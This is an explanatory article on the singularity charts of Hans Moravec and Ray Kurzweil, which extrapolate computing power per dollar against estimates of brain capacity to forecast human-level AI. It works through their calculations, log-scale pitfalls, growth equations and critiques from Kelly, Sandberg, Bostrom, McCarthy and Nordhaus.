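# Singularity charts: exponential plots of computing power and "paradigm shifts", and their use in later AGI forecasts

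## What the charts showed and how to read them

A singularity chart is a graph of long-run technological or evolutionary change that its maker offers as evidence that machine intelligence of human level or beyond is near. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, published the best-known ones between the late 1980s and 2005. One kind plots computing power, and the other plots "paradigm shifts".

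A hardware chart shows calendar years from 1900 along the bottom and computing speed per $1,000 up the side, with each gridline standing for a fixed multiple of the one below. Each dot is a computer, and the dots form a rising band that curves slightly upward. Animal names run up the right-hand edge, each at the speed that the chart-maker thinks would match its brain: an insect low down, a mouse higher, and a human near the top. The forecast is the date at which the band reaches the human label. A figure from chapter 3 of Moravec's *Robot* (1998) plots 150 machines up to 1997, and Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, concluded that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. Kurzweil's version led him to later and larger claims. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists them by date: machine intelligence equal to human intelligence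 "in range and subtlety" in 2030, and a "singularity" in 2045.

The milestone chart covers far more time. The horizontal axis shows the number of years before the present, from more than ten billion at the left to a few decades at the right, again with equal distances representing equal multiples. The vertical axis shows the gap between each event and the next. The events are "paradigm shifts", meaning whatever the list-maker counts as a major turning point, from the origin of life to agriculture and the computer. The dots form a nearly straight line sloping down to the right. Kurzweil called his version "Countdown to Singularity". He drew a general law of evolution from it, which he stated in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*: as order increases exponentially, the time between important events shrinks. The milestone chart therefore offers a reason to expect history to keep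 speeding up until the date derived from the hardware chart.

### Where the word came from

The word "singularity" is older than either chart. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The one-sentence remark includes no date or measurement.

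In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for an "intelligence explosion" without relying on a chart. If a machine surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

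Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the mechanism to a trend in computer hardware. By his own account in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first used the term "singularity" in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" and cited Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* for it. Based largely on that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

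Sandberg's 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "singularity" and sorts the main ones into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. He noted that historical data of the kind the charts use can probably neither support nor refute the last two. Even a perfectly straight line of past milestones would therefore probably not strengthen or weaken Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

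"Singularitarian" has also come to be used more loosely. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined the word. Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, narrowed it in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) to people who work to bring about a singularity. Kurzweil then applied the label to himself in a chapter of his 2005 book, and many writers now use it for anyone who predicts such an event. Yudkowsky has since advised readers to forget the word "singularity", because the kind he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

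### One series, two plots

Two graphs, each 100 millimetres tall, could plot a hypothetical case in which the computing speed that $1,000 buys starts at 1 unit and doubles every two years for forty years. One graph has a linear vertical axis. The other is a semi-log plot, which has a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000).

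| Year | Value | Height on the linear plot | Height on the semi-log plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 mm | 0 mm |
| 10 | 32 | 0.003 mm | 25 mm |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0.1 mm | 50 mm |
| 30 | 32,768 | 3 mm | 75 mm |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 100 mm | 100 mm |

On the linear plot, the line stays near the bottom for the first thirty years and rises steeply in the last ten. The position of the bend between them, the "knee", depends on the plot's scale, and the bend does not mark any event in the series. If the same series ends at year 30, with 32,768 at the top of the page, year 20 is only 3 millimetres high, the steep rise covers the ten years after it, and the knee comes a decade earlier. Wherever the graph ends, the curve passes a tenth of its full height 6.6 years before the right-hand edge, because a factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings. Changing the vertical scale alone has the same effect. If the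 axis tops out at 1,024, the line leaves the page at year 20 and the knee is near year 13.

Philip Winston redrew an exponential curve several times to show that the point where it seems to go vertical depends on where the plot ends. The technology writer Kevin Kelly combined the plots into one picture in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. In the first panel, progress appears to go vertical thirty years out. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the point that had looked vertical looks flat, and the curve appears to go vertical further to the right. Extending the curve again has the same effect. The last panel uses a log scale, where no point stands out. Kelly concluded that a singularity read off an exponential curve is always near, and therefore meaningless.

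In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that, mathematically, an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that its consequences depend on the level reached. In his example, only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings. When the network later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape, but the growth changed the world.

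Both men have a point, and together their arguments show a weakness in the hardware chart. If no place on the curve is special, a date's significance must come from something outside the curve, which in this chart is the label "human brain".

### Which growth reaches infinity

In ordinary speech, "exponential" means "explosively fast", but in mathematics it means growth by a constant factor in each equal period, and the factor can be small. Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but too slowly to make anyone rich. Two other kinds of growth appear in the singularity literature. In double exponential growth, the exponential rate rises exponentially. Hyperbolic growth has the form C/(T − t), where t is the current time, T is a fixed future date and C is a constant. The examples below all start at 1 and take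 fifty years to double for the first time.

| | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2^(t/50) | 2^(2^(t/50) − 1) | 100/(100 − t) |
| First four doublings, in years | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 29, 21, 16 | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 |
| Value in year 99 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 100 |
| Value in year 100 | 4 | 8 | none (infinite) |
| Shape on a semi-log plot | straight line | bends upward | bends upward to a vertical wall |
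| True mathematical singularity? | no | no | yes, in year 100 |

The doubling times explain the last row. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the total of 50 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 and so on never exceeds 100, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. Double exponential doublings also get shorter, but too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so the curve becomes enormous but still has a definite value on every date. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* points out that a true singularity needs a doubling time that falls to zero by a fixed date. Both critics and enthusiasts have blurred this distinction. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), which attacks the idea, describes the singularity as exponential growth worked through to its logical conclusion, although exponential growth never reaches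 a singularity.

A small change in a growth equation can change the type of growth it produces. A common model lets knowledge X grow at the rate X′ = gX^φ, where X′ is the increase per unit of time, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, and if φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg discusses some cases between these two, taken from Moravec. The equation X′ = (1 + log X)X gives a double exponential, while squaring the logarithm gives a true singularity. No historical record is likely to be clean enough to tell those two equations apart.

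Princeton CITP's claim that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially over time is too strong. Sandberg reports that several researchers found a hyperbola a good fit to world population, although the fit has failed since 1970. Such a failure should be expected, because on Sandberg's reading an infinity in a growth model marks the point where the model stops applying, much as infinities do in theories of gravity. Kurzweil's own growth model yields a double exponential, and he does not claim that growth becomes infinite. He says his metaphor is the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see.

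The more common danger is the S-curve, or logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The levelling off is hard to see early on. When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it first followed, a gap of less than one millimetre on the 100-millimetre semi-log plot above.

### What a log scale does to errors

Log scales make it possible to compare machines of very different power on one chart. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* rates machines by the exponent of ten in their operations per second: 3.7 for ENIAC, the 1940s computer, 5.5 for a classic Macintosh, 12.5 for the chess machine Deep Blue, and 15 for a supercomputer that IBM was then planning. A person with pencil and paper rates about minus two. On a linear axis with the supercomputer one metre high, Deep Blue would stand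 at 3 millimetres and the Macintosh at roughly the width of an atom. Log scales also show growth rate as the slope of a semi-log plot. A line that climbs a thousandfold in twenty years means a doubling about every two years, and the same climb in ten years means a doubling every year. If the line steepens, growth is faster than exponential, as Moravec claimed for computing from the look of his chart.

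Large errors look small on a logarithmic scale. On a chart that fits seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) into 17 centimetres, a tenfold mistake moves a dot by one centimetre, and a twofold mistake moves it by 3 millimetres, hardly more than the width of the dot. Large absolute differences are compressed too, so the distance between 10 and 100 years on the milestone chart equals the distance between one billion and ten billion. If the chart leaves out an event that separates two 50-year gaps, they become one gap of 100 years, and the dot rises by less than a third of the distance between one power of ten and the next.

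On the hardware chart, an error in the estimate of the human brain's computing power shifts the date when machines are forecast to match it. If speed doubles every two years, a tenfold error shifts the date by 6.6 years and a hundredfold error by 13 years. Kurzweil's estimates for the brain run from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, a hundredfold spread that he describes as "in the same range". Defenders of the charts can fairly reply that, because growth is exponential, even an error that large moves the date by only a decade or so.

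But experts have disagreed much more widely than that. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity with the brain was ten to forty years off. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which might leave computers ten orders of magnitude short. If computing power doubles every two years, three orders of magnitude take 20 years and ten take 66, so the same line crosses the human level in 2012 or in 2058, depending on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used.

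### Questions to put to each chart

A list of turning points in cosmic history leaves much more room for choice than a list of computers, though even with computers someone has to decide which machines to include and how to price them. Sandberg warns that recent events are better recorded and feel more dramatic, and that a list-maker can pick events to fit expectations without noticing.

The computing charts plot calculations per second per $1,000, which measures how much computing speed money buys. A machine can be fast and cheap without being able to do any particular task. The paradigm-shift charts plot the time to the next event, which is harder to interpret because it depends on which events are listed as well as when they happened.

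The human reference level is another problem. In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) complains that people who use the hardware chart admit that the animal labels might be off by a year or two, but seldom ask whether brains belong on the same axis as computers. Even a correct label would give a date only for the hardware. Vinge expected the software to be tricky enough that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

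In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil said that a straight line can be extended into the future only if time is on a linear scale, the quantity is on a log scale, and the technologies behind the trend will not saturate. The hardware chart can meet these conditions if new kinds of chip keep arriving. The milestone chart cannot, because both its axes are logarithmic, and Kurzweil said its only purpose was to show that acceleration had already happened.

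## Moravec's chart of computing power and animal brains

Moravec began comparing computers with brains because his robot was slow. As a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, he was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera, and the program took several minutes to process each picture. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, from which he estimated that matching the brain would take roughly 10^12 operations per second, or a million PDP-10s. In 1974 he added a chart of transistor prices, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. Intel had just put a computer on a single chip, and he estimated that an Apollo-scale effort could wire a million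 of them together within ten years for a few billion dollars.

### How the estimate and the date moved

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) derived the factor of a million in two ways. First, he assumed that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to a million-point image every second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. Vision occupies only about a tenth of the brain, so the factor for the whole brain is about a million. Second, he treated each of the brain's 40 billion neurons as a switch that can flip a thousand times a second. This gave 40 × 10^12 bits per second, against at most 10^7 for the PDP-10.

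The essay's price chart shows the cost of a transistor falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected computing to get cheaper faster than that for a while, and concluded that $1 million would buy human-equivalent hardware in about ten years. That implied several hundred MIPS per $1,000 by 1986, but the best value for that year in the data he published in 1998 is 0.76.

Moravec first plotted animals alongside computers in a version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) dated 1978. The log-log plot of processing power against memory includes a sponge, a slug, a bee, a chimpanzee, a human and a sperm whale. The bee sits just below a Cray supercomputer, and the human more than four orders of magnitude above it. The plot has no time axis, so the forecast still relied on the separate price chart. The later hardware chart combined the two.

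In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec began to move his predicted date later. He calculated that ten thousand of the best supercomputers would match a brain for $100 billion, and that the price would be $10 million by the twenty-first century if costs fell 10,000-fold in twenty years. He also argued from evolution, in which about 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, worms from simple vertebrates, and simple vertebrates from humans. Technology had taken thirty years to get from electronic switches to computers, and another thirty to reach semi-intelligent machines, so he expected "truly smart machines" by 2010.

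For *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started again from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it performs the equivalent of 10^9 operations per second, then scaled up to the whole brain by number of neurons, which gave 10^13. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have that much power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky later cited the 2010 date as a warning to forecasters. Ten years after the book, Moravec kept the retina figure but scaled it by volume instead.

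| Written | Brain, operations per second | Basis | Forecast for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | 10^12 | switching operations | $1 million machine by about 1986 |
| 1978 | 10^12 | switching operations and visual cortex | $10 million machine by 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | retina, scaled by neuron count | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 machine in the 2020s |

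Moravec's brain estimate rose a hundredfold in all. The last tenfold increase barely changed his date for a $1,000 machine to match the brain, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he assumed in 1988. But his nearer-term forecasts slipped. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected computer power to grow a thousandfold over the next decade, making reptile-like robots possible. In 1998 he expected robots to have lizard-like skill by 2010.

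### The 1998 calculation

Moravec's 1998 paper sets out the estimate in a few lines. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports whether there is an edge or some motion in its own small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so:

- 100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS for the retina
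- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of brain volume to retina volume = 10^8 MIPS for the brain

Moravec's estimate for the human brain works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of its 100 billion neurons. He granted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce a thousand finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

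A calculation that John Stevens published in Byte magazine in 1985 shows the size of that saving. Stevens estimated that a Cray would need at least several minutes to fully simulate ten milliseconds of one retinal cell's activity. If it took three minutes, simulating one cell in real time would require 18,000 Crays. Moravec's estimate for the entire retina, 1,000 MIPS, is equivalent to about seven Cray-1s. Both estimates can be right, because Stevens included the computing needed to simulate the cell's chemistry and electricity, while Moravec counted only what was needed to reproduce its useful output.

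Moravec offered two weak checks on the total. The first uses IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain estimate had been a hundred times larger, an efficiency of one part in 3,000 would have sounded equally plausible, because the brain did not evolve to play chess.

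The other check compares memory with computing speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 10^8 megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio in computers. But one byte per synapse is a guess, and Moravec listed devices that depart from the ratio in both directions, such as video processors and time-lapse security cameras.

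### A century of machines on one curve

The 1998 chart measures speed in MIPS and prices in 1997 dollars. Moravec's caption gives the number of machines as 150, but the data table printed with the online paper has 134 entries. The first entry is a person calculating by hand. The last is a 1997 Gateway desktop computer that delivered 119 MIPS per $1,000, more than a trillion times as much as the person. One entry is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, dated 1910 and priced at $1 million, although nobody ever built the whole machine.

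Moravec placed the animals on the chart using the same conversion he used for humans. A housefly has about 100,000 neurons, which at 1,000 instructions per second each makes 100 MIPS, so he rated a 100-MIPS self-driving van as the housefly's equal. An error in the conversion factor would shift every label in the same direction, so the animals illustrate the scale but are not separate evidence for the human level.

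Moravec described the curve as faster than exponential. He said computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. His table clearly shows a speed-up around 1980, but whether it shows the later one depends on which machines one compares. If one takes the best value in each year, computing per dollar doubled about every three years between 1960 and 1980, then about every 16 months both in the 1980s and from 1990 to 1997.

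Part of the speed-up may also come from a change in the kind of machine listed. The early entries are calculators and large institutional computers, and those from the 1990s are nearly all desktops. Small machines already gave more computing per dollar when both kinds were on sale. In 1977, for example, a Commodore PET home computer gave eight times as much per dollar as a VAX minicomputer. As desktops replaced minicomputers in the table, average computing per dollar would have risen even if neither kind had improved.

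From 119 MIPS in 1997, yearly doubling would reach 10^8 MIPS per $1,000 in 2017, and doubling every 16 months would do so around 2024. Moravec's forecast of "before 2030" was therefore more cautious than the growth rate he quoted implied.

Moravec's date in the 2020s depends as much on his judgement of what people would pay for AI as on the growth rate. He expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade, but thought no one would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person can do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Bringing the price down to that level from $10 million takes thirteen doublings of computing power per dollar. David Villa, a reader whose comments appeared with the paper, objected that $20 million would be well spent just to prove that a machine could think, and that a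 little more might buy something smarter than a person. Moravec replied that too few people with money thought AI plausible, and that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020".

### Whether the retina can stand for the brain

Scaling by volume affects the estimate more than any other step. Moravec's paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's computing power by 1,000 and put the brain at 10^6 MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. Sandberg raised this point in his comment on the paper but drew the wrong conclusion. He put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina by neuron count and inferred that Moravec's total might be too small, when a smaller multiple makes it too large.

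Moravec defended volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. This is a reasonable argument for preferring volume to neuron count, but it does not show that tissue in different parts of the brain does the same amount of computing per cubic centimetre.

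Even the volume ratio is imprecise. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain is at least 30,000 times larger. The ratio of 100,000 requires a retina with less than a third of that volume.

Sandberg also doubted that the retina is typical. It is highly optimised, repetitive and necessarily flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could do much more. Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent. The retina may have evolved to fit in more computation than average tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin, which would make his total too high. Tissue that need not be transparent may have evolved better designs, which would make it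 too low. He could not tell which effect was larger.

Counting signals between neurons gave higher figures. Sandberg grouped the cortex's 30 billion cells into about 10^8 columns, each linked to 1% of the others. Assuming 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, he got 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's total and equal to the top of Kurzweil's range. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 as a low estimate and calculated that simulating every neuron individually would require about 10^17.

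Bostrom accepted that programmers might eventually replace whole groups of neurons with more efficient code and reach Moravec's figure of 1,000 instructions per neuron. But if they had to build a complete artificial brain before they understood those groups well enough, the more efficient code would come too late to speed up the arrival of the first human-level machine. This is a serious difficulty for the 1998 estimate. Moravec knew what the retina computes, so he could estimate how much computing power an efficient substitute would need, but nobody knew what a substitute for most of the brain would have to do.

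### How far an error moves the date

If computing per dollar doubles every year, it rises about a thousandfold per decade, so a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the forecast by only about ten years. Bostrom could therefore allow a thousandfold range in that estimate and still argue for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

The next table shows when a $1,000 machine would reach each estimate of the brain's computing power, assuming a constant growth rate from the 119 MIPS per $1,000 that Moravec recorded for 1997.

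| Gain per decade | Delay from a thousandfold error | 10^6 MIPS (neuron count) | 10^8 MIPS (Moravec) | 10^10 MIPS (Sandberg) | 10^11 MIPS (Bostrom's high figure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 10 years | 2010 | 2017 | 2023 | 2027 |
| 100-fold | 15 years | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 32-fold | 20 years | 2023 | 2036 | 2050 | 2056 |
| 10-fold | 30 years | 2036 | 2056 | 2076 | 2086 |

Choosing the highest brain estimate instead of the lowest shifts the date by 17 years in the top row and by 50 years in the bottom row. Even if Moravec's own brain estimate is exactly right, the date ranges from 2017 to 2056 depending on growth. The defence that errors hardly matter therefore works only as long as rapid growth continues. Moravec had reasons to think it would. Engineers had predicted the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s, but progress had sped up instead. He also pointed to laboratory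 devices, such as quantum dots, that might replace ordinary transistors.

### Machines or ideas

To forecast machine intelligence from these hardware dates, Moravec also had to claim that AI improves as quickly as its researchers get faster computers. His thesis adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, disagreed. Moravec recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and joked that AI lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

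In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which survives in Stanford's files, McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. Moravec was asking for a millionfold increase. McCarthy also thought that the computers of the time could achieve human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough, but he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the increase Moravec wanted.

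He also proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could process one image as fully as the brain does in 160,000 seconds, less than two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model would need about nine hours. If brute force could solve vision, Moravec should be able to demonstrate it on a single picture. The test distinguishes a program that is too slow from one that nobody knows how to write. Moravec's complaint about experiments is a partial answer. When each trial takes days, a researcher can try very few ideas, so slow computers also make it harder to find a program that works.

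Moravec's main evidence was the history of AI. From 1960 to 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because laboratories moved from machines costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations. After 1990 that power doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. Chess programs, which had access to supercomputers throughout, improved steadily from 1956 to Deep Blue.

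The economist Robin Hanson, in another of the published comments, pointed out that this record had a selection problem. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and progress in chess could not show that faster machines would help with those. The thirty-year stall is also weak evidence for either view, since McCarthy would have expected slow progress too if the ideas were missing. Moravec thought that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) he accepted that existing hardware could plausibly seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous" for sensing.

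Hanson also asked whether AI would advance faster if its funders dismissed most researchers and gave the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. If the funders dismiss half of them and double the computing power of the others, the hardware is ready in year 19. If they keep only ten researchers and give each a supercomputer, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. This was a large concession, because it means the date depends on the amount of experimenting as well as the price of a computer, and his chart tracks only the price.

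Moravec's forecasts for robots allowed for some of this. In the caption to the 1998 chart, he predicted humanlike robots "before the middle of the next century". In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after he expected home computers to have that much power.

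## Kurzweil's chart of calculations per second per $1,000

Moravec estimated when human-level machines would arrive by judging what people would pay. Kurzweil plotted nearly the same quantity, calculations per second (cps) per $1,000, but fitted an equation to the data and extended it to the mid-twenty-first century. He also gave a theory of why the trend should outlast the silicon chip.

Kurzweil published the chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in the online essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The essay plots 49 calculators and computers, priced in constant dollars, and sorts them into five successive technologies. These began with electromechanical tabulators, followed by the relay machines of wartime codebreakers, vacuum-tube computers such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, the transistor computers of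 the first space launches, and integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law covers.

The points bend upward on a semi-log plot. Kurzweil estimated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that a new technology had taken over each time an old one reached its limits. He expected that engineers would no longer be able to shrink transistors by 2019, and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come next.

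Horizontal levels on the chart mark the computing power of an insect, a mouse, one human brain and all human brains together. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, works out only the two human levels.

| Version | One human brain | Basis | $1,000 computer matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | 2 × 10^16 cps | 200 calculations a second on each connection | 2020 |
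| 2001 essay | 2 × 10^16 cps | the same | about 2023 |
| 2005 appendix | 10^16 cps | reproducing what each brain region does | about 2023 |

The introduction to an interview with Kurzweil (2003), in *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change*, gives the date for the first book. The figure of 2 × 10^16 is the product of 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second on each connection. Both of Kurzweil's figures are at least a hundred times Moravec's 10^14.

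The essay and the appendix also both predict that one cent will buy the computing power of a human brain around 2037, and that $1,000 will buy that of the whole human race, or ten billion brains, around 2049. The appendix predicts that machine intelligence will be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before mid-century. That claim comes from its estimate that about a trillion dollars a year is available for computing. This is a billion times $1,000, so if $1,000 matches the human race, a year's spending matches it a billion times over.

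### The fitted formula

The essay and the appendix use the same formula for S, the cps that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 buys one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or slightly more than a day. In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys 2.5 billion calculations a second. The growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 (20.40/6.00) in a century. The table gives the formula's values over two centuries.

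| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 10^26 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 10^58 | 4 months |

Kurzweil could halve his brain estimate in 2005 and keep the same dates because, at the formula's rate of growth, a factor of two shifts them by less than a year. The appendix also gives a much higher estimate, 10^19 cps, for simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection. Using that estimate delays the match only from 2023 to 2031.

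From 2000 onward, the essay's figures count the kind of calculations that neural networks need. Kurzweil expected these to make up most computing and to cost no more than a hundredth as much as ordinary calculations. He equated the saving to about six years, so without it, his date for $1,000 of computing to match a human brain would be near 2029. But the formula has no jump at 2000, which makes it hard to see where the saving enters, and the 2005 appendix repeats the formula without mentioning the saving.

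### The growth equations

Kurzweil explained the curve with what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that evolution, in which he included technology, uses the methods that one stage produces to create the next, so the stages come faster and faster. Chip designers, for instance, use computers to design better computers. He added that as a technology becomes more productive, people put more resources into it, which speeds up its progress further.

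The 2005 appendix turns this into equations. V is the speed of computation per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and c1 to c4 are constants.

1. Speed is proportional to knowledge: V = c1·W.
2. Computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed: dW/dt = c2·V.
3. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so it grows exponentially: W = W0·e^(c1·c2·t).
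4. Now let the resources that people spend on computing, N, grow exponentially as well: N = c3·e^(c4·t). Knowledge then grows in proportion to speed times resources: dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t)·W.
5. Dividing by W and integrating gives a double exponential: W = W0·exp[(c1·c2·c3/c4)·e^(c4·t)].

Kurzweil assumed the relations between speed and knowledge and between computing and new knowledge, as well as the exponential rise in spending, and he measured none of the four constants. He fitted only the final curve, whose three numbers (6.00, 20.40 and 11.00) come from the prices and speeds of machines. A good fit therefore supports the shape of the curve but gives little support to the explanation.

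In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of computing rises at the same rate as spending on computing. The fitted growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, so spending would also have to rise 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2% a year. The appendix puts spending at a trillion dollars in 2005, which would imply more than $270 billion in 1900, when the industry made adding machines and punched-card tabulators. Spending must have grown far faster than 1.2% a year, and in Kurzweil's equations that would have made computing accelerate much more than it did. He called the first equation conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects, but the mismatch suggests that some part of the model overstates growth, perhaps the assumption that twice the resources produce new knowledge twice as fast.

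The 2001 essay contains an algebra error. Kurzweil described its final equation, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), as a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the equation simplifies to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), whose growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. The 2005 version corrects the error.

The appendix also derives a double exponential without including spending. Kurzweil suggested that a network of n users is worth about n·log(n), since doubling the size of the internet increases its value to each user but does not double that value. Adding a term of that form to the growth of knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W·ln W, the same equation that Sandberg took from Moravec. Kurzweil also considered steeper equations that reach infinity at a finite date, but rejected them partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter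 and energy, and partly because he thought the data matched a double exponential.

### Computing before the Second World War

The claim that one curve spans the whole century depends on machines from before 1945, which have the weakest data. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the Yale economist Nordhaus drew heavily on Moravec's figures and also used Kurzweil's. The sources contained no explanation of the numbers for the earliest machines, and he got no useful answer when he asked about them. He and a colleague found at least partial performance data for 10 of the 18 earliest systems. He considered the estimates for 1890 to 1945 potentially unreliable.

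Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain in efficiency in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001, performance grew by an average of 55% a year, doubling about every 19 months. For the published version of the study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he enlarged the sample to 253 devices and estimated growth before the 1940s at about 3% a year, probably close to the growth rate of the whole economy. His statistical test dates the acceleration to 1944, although it cannot rule out the neighbouring years.

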